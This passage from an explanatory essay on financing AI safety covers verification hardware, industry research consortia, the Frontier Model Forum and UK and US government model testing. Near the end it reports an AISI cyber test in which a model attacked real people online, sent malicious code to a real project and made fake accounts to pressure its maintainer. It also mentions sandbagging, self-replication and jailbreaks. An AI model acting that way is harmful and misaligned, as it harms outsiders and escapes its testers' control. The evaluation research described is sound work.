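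Slow connections can carry users' questions and the model's answers, but they delay training. One full update to a model with a trillion parameters is about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Sending it would take 20 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection and more than a day at 10 megabytes a second. Operators could retrofit existing data centres by changing the network equipment, but inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had changed it back.

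Delaney suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of these retrofitting devices. This seems to be the only explicit proposal of such a commitment for a particular AI safety product. A commenter on the forum post mentioned a group considering one for "AI safety credits", but didn't explain what a credit would be. Delaney took the retrofit idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose "Plan A" for slowing AI would cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that many of the systems the plan needs do not exist yet. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo urged hardware companies to set up divisions to build them.

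Equipment that verifies how a data centre uses its chips is a second candidate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every wire between a data centre's computers and the outside world, which compute a short fingerprint of all the data that passes. An auditor can later pick a fingerprint, demand the data behind it, and have a secure facility check that it came from permitted work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system that checks random samples of a data centre's records. It could show whether the data centre was training a model or running one not on an approved list.

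The think tank IFP wants to build verification into chips. Its paper *Faster AI diffusion through hardware-based verification* describes an extra processor, in a tamper-proof casing, that could prove a model had passed an evaluation without revealing anything else about the model.

Writing the product standard for such equipment would be harder than for a vaccine, because the customer may want the equipment to fail. A data centre's owner could spend months trying to get around a device in its own building, or might switch to training methods that need less communication between chips. A standard that only limited the speed of the connections could therefore quickly go out of date. The judges would have to give prototypes to well-funded attackers and measure how much they slowed any kind of training. If the device were used to enforce an agreement between the US and China, both countries would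 also have to trust the judges.

Standard testing services, such as a fixed set of evaluations for dangerous chemistry knowledge, are easier to specify than new hardware. But they also need much less money upfront, so suppliers have less to lose if a customer later demands a lower price, and ordinary contracts are usually enough. AISI already buys testing this way. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), a notice from the UK's science department, records a contract for testing language models on chemistry, and DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* set out a plan to buy AI research services from several suppliers. A commitment to buy a set number of tests over several years could still help a small evaluator hire staff.

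### Customers without a legal duty

Poor countries wanted the pneumococcal vaccine but couldn't afford it. Data centre owners can easily afford a $4,000 device, but few would want one that stops them from using their chips for training. A top-up does not solve this, because an owner who loses money by installing the device would turn it down even if it were free.

Companies have more reason to buy verification technology. IFP expects demand from developers that want to prove claims about their models without revealing them, and from data centre companies that want to show customers that nobody has tampered with their work. Verification hardware could also protect models from theft. IFP compares verification to the odometer, which made used cars easier to sell because buyers no longer had to guess the mileage. Yet IFP doubts that companies will develop the technology on their own, because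 none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. Customers might also pay for protection against theft but not for the features that limit training.

Governments that agreed to limit AI and wanted to check on each other would need far more of this equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking what data centres do could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort to develop and install the hardware. But *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* judges that countries currently prefer to speed up AI development, and that being able to verify an agreement would probably not change their minds. Even an agreement might not create demand for the devices. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that American and Chinese inspectors could verify compliance without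 new technology if they had access to each company's buildings and internal messages.

If a company deciding whether to develop the device sees a 20% chance that an agreement will bring customers, its 50% chance of technical success becomes a 10% chance of getting paid. The minimum top-up then rises from $16,000 to $80,000, and the sponsor has to promise $400 million for a device that costs $40 million to develop.

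The sponsor could remove that risk by promising to buy all 5,000 devices, whether or not anybody installs them. If the device worked, this would cost $100 million, including the $4,000 production cost of each device. The sponsor would lose the protection of the copayment and might be left with devices nobody wants. A government that thought an agreement could come suddenly might reasonably want a stockpile, but a tested design would provide much of the same benefit for less money. IFP estimates that about $30 million over three years could produce a mature prototype of its verification hardware, which industry could then develop further.

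That kind of push funding looks like the better first step while there are no customers. A purchase commitment would become more useful once engineers knew what to write in the standard and somebody had a reason to install the device. A law could provide that reason, but if it made owners pay the full price, the commitment would mainly help get factories built in time.

The market for removing carbon dioxide from the air shows that a sponsor can create demand for something few people need to buy. According to the forum post, Frontier promised $925 million in 2022, about 30 times all previous spending on carbon removal. Frontier hopes that government policy will eventually create a lasting market. However, each tonne of carbon removed does some good whatever happens elsewhere, while restricting one data centre achieves little if developers can train the same model in another.

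### Why alignment research fits badly

An advance market commitment pays per unit, which doesn't suit a method for aligning AI. Once one developer has the method, others can copy it at almost no cost, so there is no sensible price per copy or number of copies to buy. A sponsor could pay for each model that used the method, but that would subsidize the use of a safeguard rather than research. Like an alignment prize, the commitment would also lack an agreed test of success.

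With vaccines, the copayment makes up for some flaws in a standard, because a health ministry is unlikely to pay for a vaccine that doesn't protect its people. AI developers would be less reliable judges of alignment methods, because they favour the ones that improve their products. The copayment would therefore steer the sponsor's money towards research that the market already supports.

### The UK's commitment for AI chips

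No government or foundation appears to have made an advance market commitment for an AI safety product as of early December 2026. The UK has made one for AI chips. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* reports that ministers first pledged £100 million for inference chips that met set performance standards, an approach modelled on the country's Covid vaccine purchases. The government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million in June.

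In December, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced contracts worth £146.8 million for three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (*British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million*, 2026). Their chips will go into the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers, and DSIT expects the first of them to be running in early 2028 (*Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*).

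The government is the customer, so the companies don't have to worry about whether anyone else will buy. But the aim is to build up a British chip industry, and about the only connection to safety is that AISI may get to use the chips. The hardware plan also includes £18 million for research on hardware security, such as protecting a chip's memory from attack, but this is push funding.

A separate £100 million scheme comes closer to making the government a first customer for safety work. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* describes research contracts worth £250,000 to £10 million, some of them for ways to assess and reduce the risks of AI agents, with the National Cyber Security Centre as a partner. The scheme pays companies to develop and test a product but does not promise to buy it afterwards.

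The UK could test a safety commitment on its own computers by ordering devices that restrict some of them to inference. The new machine that will house the British chips should eventually draw 20 to 30 megawatts, which is enough for 200 to 300 racks at roughly 100 kilowatts each. If each rack needed one device, the government would get at most 300 devices instead of 5,000, but it would still have to promise $80 million in top-ups to make the $40 million investment worthwhile.

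## Research bodies funded by industry

Companies can also pool their own money for research. The shared project in the first section costs $1 and returns 40 cents to each of three developers, so no developer would pay for it alone. If the three split the cost, each pays 33 cents and gains about 7 cents.

Joint funding works as long as each company believes the project would collapse without it. In a larger group, one departure hardly matters, so companies have a reason to free ride. The group can deter this by sharing results only with its members, but then the research doesn't make anyone else's models safer.

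Members also withhold some of their findings. A company earns more by keeping a cheaper training method to itself than by sharing it, and the same is true of a safety technique that makes its product more reliable. Competitors therefore tend to pool work on things they don't compete over, such as machines they buy from the same suppliers or attacks that threaten them all.

### SEMATECH and the cost of duplicated research

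Fourteen US chip makers formed the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, when Japanese competitors were taking their market. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Defense Department roughly matched the dues, which gave SEMATECH about $200 million a year. Members also lent it about 220 of its 400 technical staff.

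SEMATECH worked on chip manufacturing and could not design or sell chips. For instance, it bought and tested machines that each member would otherwise have tested separately. At first, members had two years of exclusive use of its knowledge, and equipment makers had to wait a year before selling outsiders a machine developed with its help. SEMATECH dropped both rules after complaints, but members could still get new machines six to nine months early.

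The dues burdened small companies most, and those companies also had less say over the research. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had turned from developing advanced manufacturing processes to handing out cash to equipment makers.

Joining SEMATECH could have raised companies' research spending by committing them to work that benefits the whole industry, or lowered it by letting them stop repeating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow compared 71 companies, including six members, and found that SEMATECH cut members' research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or $300 million a year, even counting the dues.

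A government that pays $100 million a year and sees private research fall by $300 million has reason to worry about crowding out. But the companies may have lost nothing. In Irwin and Klenow's model, a member's useful research is

$$R_E = R_I + (1+\lambda)\,\theta\,R_S$$

where $R_I$ is its own research spending, $R_S$ is the dues of all members together, $\lambda$ is the government's match (1 if it matches the dues in full), and $\theta$ is how much of its own research a dollar spent by SEMATECH can replace. With 14 equal members each paying 1% of sales, and the government doubling the total, SEMATECH's budget equals 28% of one member's sales. A member can then cut its own research by $28\theta$% of sales without knowing any less, and after paying its dues it saves $(28\theta - 1)$%.

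A saving of 1.4% implies that $\theta$ is about 0.09. Each dollar SEMATECH spent therefore replaced about 9 cents of research spending at each of 14 companies, or about $1.20 in total. Irwin and Klenow conclude that this kind of saving does not justify a subsidy, because companies should be willing to pay for it themselves.

The estimate is shaky. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. One published fall of 1.04 percentage points shrank to 0.01 when they recalculated it, although another, of 1.53 points, held up. When they added more companies and years, the estimates changed a lot depending on which companies and years they included. They still think members probably cut their research somewhat.

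They also object to the conclusion about subsidies, since shared research can make further research worthwhile. For example, two companies might each need $6 million of preliminary work before a $4 million project that would earn $8 million. Alone, each would spend $10 million to earn $8 million, so neither would start. If they split the cost of the preliminary work, each would spend $7 million and both would go ahead.

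SEMATECH's members paid more after the subsidy ended in 1996 than they had before, which is the clearest evidence that the consortium was useful. It also raises the question of how much of the earlier subsidy was necessary.

AI developers could save money in the same way by sharing tests for dangerous biological knowledge, which several of them now build separately. As with any crowding out, the gain for safety depends on how they spend the savings.

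### Research that its sponsors may not want

Chip makers wanted accurate results from SEMATECH, because a wrong answer about a machine would have cost them money. Car makers don't have the same incentive when they fund research on exhaust fumes. In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry set up the Health Effects Institute to study air pollution, with funding from both.

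The institute's first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. The current chair is a former head of the US nuclear regulator, and the Health Effects Institute (2025) lists nobody from the EPA or a vehicle maker on its board. One committee of outside scientists chooses the studies and another reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not the sponsors like them.

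The Six Cities study was the hardest test of this arrangement. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported on about 8,000 adults in six US cities. They found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on the study when it proposed limits on fine particles in 1996, and industry groups demanded the data. Harvard refused because it had promised participants confidentiality, but it asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

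The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and the team had full access to the records. In 2000 it reported that the data were in good order and put the difference in death rates at 28%. It also found that the effect was weaker among people with more education. Because the institute got much of its money from vehicle makers, and the result was expensive for them, its confirmation was more convincing than another one from Harvard would have been.

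The balance between sponsors needs to be maintained. In the year to June 2025, the EPA provided $7.4 million of the institute's $13.3 million revenue and industry $5.3 million. But the EPA's grants for the main air pollution programme had fallen from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, and only new contracts for energy research made up the difference. If the EPA withdrew, the institute would lose the sponsor with the strongest interest in enforcing its rules.

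The tobacco industry's research council also had a board of scientists. The heads of the largest US tobacco companies founded it in 1954 with the public relations executive John Hill, who persuaded them that funding science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Its purpose was to sow doubt about the link between smoking and disease. Until 1958 the council handled both research grants and public relations, according to an archive history in SNAC's *New York (State). Dept. of Law*.

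The council spent well over $200 million in four decades, much of it on respectable university research. Critics quoted by the Minnesota Daily said that its scientific board approved grants for basic science, while industry lawyers controlled a separate set of "special projects". When it sued the companies, the Department of Justice (2003) also argued that lawyers recommended which of these projects to approve.

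In a 1998 settlement with US states, the companies agreed to dissolve the council. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that they had deceived the public for decades, and barred them from re-creating it, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes.

The respectable grants also helped the industry. A scientist could do honest work on how cells turn cancerous without addressing whether cigarettes cause cancer, while the companies pointed to the research as a sign that the question was still open. Good individual projects are therefore weak evidence that a fund is sound. An AI fund could pay for excellent research on terrorists and hackers without funding any on whether its sponsors test their models properly.

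Sponsorship can also affect the conclusions directly. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others.

Drug research shows a milder version of the same pattern. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, so if 50 out of 100 other studies reported this, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. They were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

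Some of this may be innocent, because companies try to test products they expect to work. The sponsored studies did not score worse on standard measures of quality, and they were somewhat better at concealing from participants and researchers who was getting which treatment. But a company can influence a result without any visible flaw in the study, for example by comparing its drug with a low dose of a rival's. An AI developer could do the same by choosing tests its model is likely to pass. A reviewer who reads one study at a time won't catch this, so it matters who chooses the questions.

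### Inspection by competitors

Nuclear utilities went further than shared research and let competitors inspect them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island because they believed one more accident could ruin them all. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as saying that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

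INPO membership is formally voluntary, but Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks a non-member plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Plant owners also have a financial stake in each other's safety, because US law makes them share the cost of a large accident at any plant. Safer plants earn more, too. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

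Even so, INPO has needed the regulator. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, describes how managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania ignored INPO's criticism for years. In 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for new leadership, and senior executives left.

Newcomers are harder to recruit. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many newcomers have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the savings and tend to regard INPO as more bureaucracy. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to reduce its own inspections, partly on the grounds that the industry polices itself well.

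AI developers share the fear that one company's disaster would hurt them all. But they don't share liability, and no insurer or regulator seems to require them to let competitors inspect them. Without such pressure, an AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations would probably attract the companies that needed it least.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Safety Fund

The AI industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, is much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes advice on safety practices, passes confidential warnings between members and supports outside research. Members commit money for at least three years, according to a summary of the membership terms on Longterm Wiki. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in 2024 and $3 million in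 2025. Its board has six people, one from each member, and most work on policy or public affairs.

The four founders and several philanthropic donors created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million, which later grew to $12 million. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran it at first. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients that the fund had approached. The second, an open competition, gave just over $5.2 million to 11 of more than 100 applicants.

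The AI Safety Fund had some good rules. Its *RFP* (2024), a call for research on AI agents, stated that the fund was independent of its donors and would not reject applicants for criticising them. The fund favoured open publication unless the results could do harm. But it limited projects to a year and $500,000, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* restricted the money to research on models already in use. This excluded research on the most capable models in the months before release, when a finding could still change what the developer does.

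At least one project produced a result that was probably unwelcome to its sponsors. The nonprofit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. In 2025 SecureBio and its partners reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Another grantee wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. At the end of 2025, reviewers were still assessing whether publishing them would help attackers.

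The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to July 2026, on subjects such as security and how much biological knowledge a model can have before it needs stronger safeguards. The Forum has since released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The method scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is taking comments on the method until 21 December 2026, according to its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

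Members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Competitors should be willing to share this kind of knowledge, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the members keep to themselves.

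Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund and awarded the second round that November. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says that the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. Little can be left, because the Forum's director told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum had already allocated more than $10 million. No new donations or third open round seem to have followed by early December.

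The whole $12 million would cover less than three hours of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Coefficient Giving committed almost 30 times as much to AI safety in August 2026 alone. At SEMATECH's membership rate of 1% of revenue, before the cap, Anthropic would have owed a common fund $170 million for that quarter. Even with the cap of $15 million a year per member, six members would raise $90 million a year. The developers spend far more than $12 million on their own safety research, but they choose the questions and decide what to publish.

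### Grants from individual developers

Some developers also support outside researchers directly. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling very advanced AI, with help from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The grants came out of the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded five months later, and a developer can drop an outside programme just as quickly.

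Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, offers researchers access to its models and help from its staff for up to six months, but its call for proposals specifies no sum of money. The short application includes a one-page summary, and the company decides within a week of the deadline. According to Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants*, the company judges proposals on relevance, feasibility and simplicity. If a proposal is for a new test, the company also considers whether the test measures what it is meant to measure.

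The access may be more useful than money to a university team whose salaries are already funded. But the company chooses the projects, and a researcher who hopes for access again next year has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. A contract that guarantees the right to publish would help, but the company could still turn down the next application. Companies' contributions to government programmes, such as OpenAI's to the Alignment Project, raise a similar worry.

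### Rules that kept sponsors at a distance

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses the work | Outside check on the sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Chip makers, and the US government until 1996 | Members | Government paid half |
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and industry | Outside scientists | Separate review committee, public results |
| INPO | Nuclear utilities | INPO, under industry oversight | Regulator and insurers |
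| Tobacco council | Tobacco companies | Scientific board, but lawyers for special projects | None until the lawsuits |
| AI Safety Fund | AI developers and philanthropists | Meridian until 2025, then the Forum | None apparent since 2025 |

SEMATECH needed little protection from its sponsors because the sponsors wanted the truth about their machines. For AI safety, the most important comparison is between the Health Effects Institute and the tobacco council, since both studied the harm done by their sponsors' products.

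Both the Health Effects Institute and the tobacco council had a scientific board, but the council lacked most of the institute's other protections. The institute's board chose all of its research, and a sponsor that disliked those choices had no other way to direct research there. Typically, half the institute's money came from a regulator that would have objected to a whitewash. Reviewers who had not chosen a study judged its results, and the institute did no public relations for the car industry.

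The AI Safety Fund had several of these features while Meridian ran it. It still has philanthropic donors, a record of funding independent groups and a stated preference for open results. The Forum, which now runs the fund, also has a policy against lobbying, according to its director (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But the Forum's whole board works for the developers, so the fund is hardly independent of them. The fund also has no government money or regular income, and developers don't have to give its grantees data.

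These facts do not make the Forum comparable to the tobacco council. There is no sign that it has buried a result or steered a grant away from a critic, and the virology test suggests that it has not. So little money is left that it may not matter much who controls it. Control would matter if the developers contributed $90 million a year, and they should then let a board with no developers on it choose the projects.

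### Problems that only the companies can see

Developers have a serious argument for keeping some influence over the research agenda. They know where the problems are because they see attacks on their models, odd behaviour during training and capabilities that the public will learn about months later. A committee of professors might spend its money on problems that are already out of date. Meserole told Congress that policymakers need trusted channels for this kind of information, and recommended strengthening the existing ones instead of building new institutions.

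INPO's history partly supports the argument. Devanney credits its success to inspectors who were experienced plant operators and knew what to look for. But these inspectors worked at other plants or for INPO, so no company inspected itself.

Meserole's main example is less helpful to the companies. He argued that the hacking abilities of the 2026 models should have surprised no one, because researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a difficult programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. Most leading models then reached about 80%, and one of Anthropic's scored 93%. The forecast came from outside researchers, including Marius Hobbhahn, head of the nonprofit Apollo Research, and did not depend on companies' secrets.

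Companies can contribute their knowledge without choosing who gets funding. The Health Effects Institute's *About HEI* describes how industry, government and others help guide the institute's priorities, while independent experts select the studies. An AI fund could likewise ask developers to propose problems.

That would work for problems that developers want solved, such as jailbreaks and stolen models. A developer is much less likely to propose research on its own weak monitoring or a rushed release. The Forum's confidential channel does not solve this, because members decide what to put into it and the public can't see it. Outsiders can find such problems reliably only if they have access to the company's models and records.

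## Government bodies that test AI models

The major frontier developers give AISI some access to new models so that it can examine them before release. They have made similar arrangements with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. These arrangements are voluntary, so both bodies depend on the goodwill of the companies they check.

The UK set up AISI in November 2023. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that companies have no common standard for testing their own models, and that only governments can run some of the tests that matter for national security. To judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work, a tester needs knowledge that governments keep secret. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, gave a simpler reason in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "Companies can't be left to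 mark their own homework."

### From the access agreement to the report

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. One of the first models tested this way was OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The American and British institutes tested it together, and AISI lists their joint evaluation under 18 December 2024.

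Testers need a version of the model with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers don't get. A released model will probably refuse to help with a cyberattack. That shows that its safeguards work, but not how well it could hack without them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes such a test from July 2026, when AISI measured the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards.

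AISI tested Mythos 5 with a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard exercise in computer security. It gave the model a simulated network and told it to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag. A program can check whether the model has found the right flag, so testers can repeat the challenge many times. AISI ran it 43 times.

The repetition matters because a model may succeed only occasionally. If it succeeds in a fraction $p$ of independent attempts, the chance that a tester sees no success at all in $n$ attempts is

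$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that succeeds in 2% of its break-in attempts has a 42% chance of failing all 43, and the tester might then report that it can't do the task. An attacker who made 500 attempts with the same model would almost certainly get in.

AISI similarly warned in a July 2026 briefing that lower-budget tests may understate AI cyber risks. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises the briefing. Readers of a cyber risk estimate should ask how much computing the testers used, because tests that use too little can miss a model's capabilities.

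Testers also have to draw out a model's full abilities, which may require better tools, clearer instructions or extra training. AISI treats this as its own research subject. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI tests for sandbagging and for other abilities a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself to another computer. It also measures models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, and its staff try to break the safeguards that ordinary users will face.

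The two institutes tested o1 on hacking, biology, and software and AI development. In the US institute's hacking tests, o1 solved 45% of the challenges, while the best earlier model solved 35%. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time.

The developer learns of the findings before the public does. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), says AISI helps companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are in wide use. AISI also briefs British ministers and allied governments, and works with the UK's security agencies. The public gets a selection of the results, sometimes after the model is on sale. For example, OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the joint evaluation is dated 13 days later.

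The developer does not have to act on the findings. AISI can recommend a fix or a delay but can't order either. If a fix would take three months and a rival is about to release a better model, AISI can only try to persuade the developer to make it.

### What AISI has produced

By March 2026, AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, or about one a month since it was founded. These figures come from the 2025–26 accounts of its parent department, DSIT (2026).

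There seems to be no exact public count of the weaknesses AISI has found. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that there were a large number, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) puts the number at dozens. An exact count would not tell us much. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports vulnerabilities in every system AISI tested, so the total depends on how long staff keep looking.

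The difficulty of finding weaknesses is more informative. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. Some safeguards have improved a lot, but others remain weak.

It isn't clear how much credit AISI deserves for the improvement. Developers also pay their own staff and outside experts to attack their models, and they might have found many of the same flaws soon afterward. AISI's contribution is the flaws that developers would otherwise have missed or left unfixed. A developer could help measure this by listing the flaws it already knows about before it sees AISI's findings, but neither side seems to publish such a comparison.

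AISI has a stronger claim to credit for information that no company had much reason to publish. Success rates on its self-replication tests, in which a model tries to copy itself, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A model that passes these controlled tests could not necessarily copy itself in the real world, where people may be trying to stop it. But outsiders would struggle to see the trend if each developer ran its own version of the test and kept the results private.

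In another study, AISI compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

This makes early testing of closed models more useful to a government. If AISI finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model today, it can expect a downloadable model to have a similar ability in about half a year, possibly without working safeguards. That gives banks and hospitals a rough deadline for repairing their systems. AISI can test open-weight models without permission, but only once they are available to everyone else.

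Inspect, AISI's open-source software for building and running evaluations, is probably its most widely shared product. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. Sharing software makes it easier for testers to repeat each other's tests, and new evaluators don't have to build everything from scratch. A grant could also have paid for Inspect, but AISI relies on it for its own tests, so it has a good reason to keep maintaining it after a grant would have ended.

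Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to build on this by doing more research on international problems, such as verifying what data centres do. They argue that AISI is a credible go-between because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They also think it should not become a research funder, since this would stretch its technical staff. The worry is fair, given the work its researchers put into the Alignment Project.

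### The test that reached a real software project

The July 2026 test of Mythos 5 went wrong. On 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet, as it normally did for cyber tests at the time. After the discovery, AISI reviewed 122 runs of the challenge by several models. In 10 of them, a model had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises AISI's incident report.

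Anthropic counts nine such runs among Mythos 5's 43, or 21%. If these belong to the same set, only one of the other 79 runs went wrong, or about 1%. Of the 19 separate actions that AISI listed, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

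Nobody had instructed Mythos 5 to attack outsiders, and it often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) to find out whether this was an honest mistake. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly.

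Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think that nothing is real. This guidance is useful for anyone who runs evaluations, and AISI would not have produced it without the accident.

AISI admitted that its choices had partly enabled the attack. It has since tightened its monitoring and the barriers around its tests, and it no longer connects cyber tests to the internet by default. This last change is sensible, but it may make the tests less realistic, since a real attacker would have internet access.

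The incident suggests that dangerous testing isn't safe just because a government does it. AISI ran a capable hacking model with its safeguards off on a live network, and the test involved a software maintainer who had never agreed to take part. A better-funded tester could have made the same mistake.

But AISI handled the aftermath well. It published an incident report on 4 August, a week after its security team noticed the problem, and the longer investigation in October. Anthropic published its own investigation on the same day. AISI had an interest in blaming the model and Anthropic in blaming the test, so it helps that readers can compare the two accounts.

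### Budgets in London and Washington

DSIT's accounts include £240 million for AISI over the four years from April 2026, or £60 million a year. AISI has put the figure at £66 million a year on its website. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing. In October 2026, the government promised AISI another £120 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* adds that a separate AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million to detect and track biological threats.

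CAISSI gets $10 million a year. The table compares this with AISI's funding and two proposals in Congress. It uses the October 2026 exchange rate and assumes that AISI will spend the extra £120 million over the same four years as the rest of its funding.

| Body or proposal | Amount | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240m over four years | $80m |
| AISI with the extra £120m | £360m over four years | $121m |
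| CAISSI in 2026 | $10m a year | $10m |
| House bill for CAISSI | $20m a year | $20m |
| Withdrawn amendment to the bill | $100m a year | $100m |

CAISI therefore has about an eighth of AISI's budget, or a twelfth if AISI's new money is included, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in the United States. The Health Effects Institute has a larger income than CAISI. The research group Epoch AI also receives more, about $23 million a year, from a single Coefficient Giving grant.

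AISI has a budget of £66 million a year and tests about 13 models a year, which works out to roughly £5 million (nearly $7 million) per model. The true cost of a test must be much lower, because the budget also pays for research and grants. But at that rate, CAISI, the smaller body, could afford to do the same work for only one or two models a year. If AISI is right that the most informative tests are expensive, CAISI will have to test fewer models or accept less reliable results.

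A bill in the House of Representatives would establish the American centre in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budgets.

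The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, which would have given the centre more funding than AISI had at the time. He withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. That cap could matter as much as the money, since a testing body with a large budget and few experts would end up hiring contractors to do the testing.

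OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre. It may want a competent tester, particularly one with the security clearances to test models for weapons knowledge. It may also hope that a stronger federal testing body will weaken the case for separate state laws. Obernolte is drafting a broader bill that would establish the centre in law and override many state AI laws.

### Seventeen days without new models

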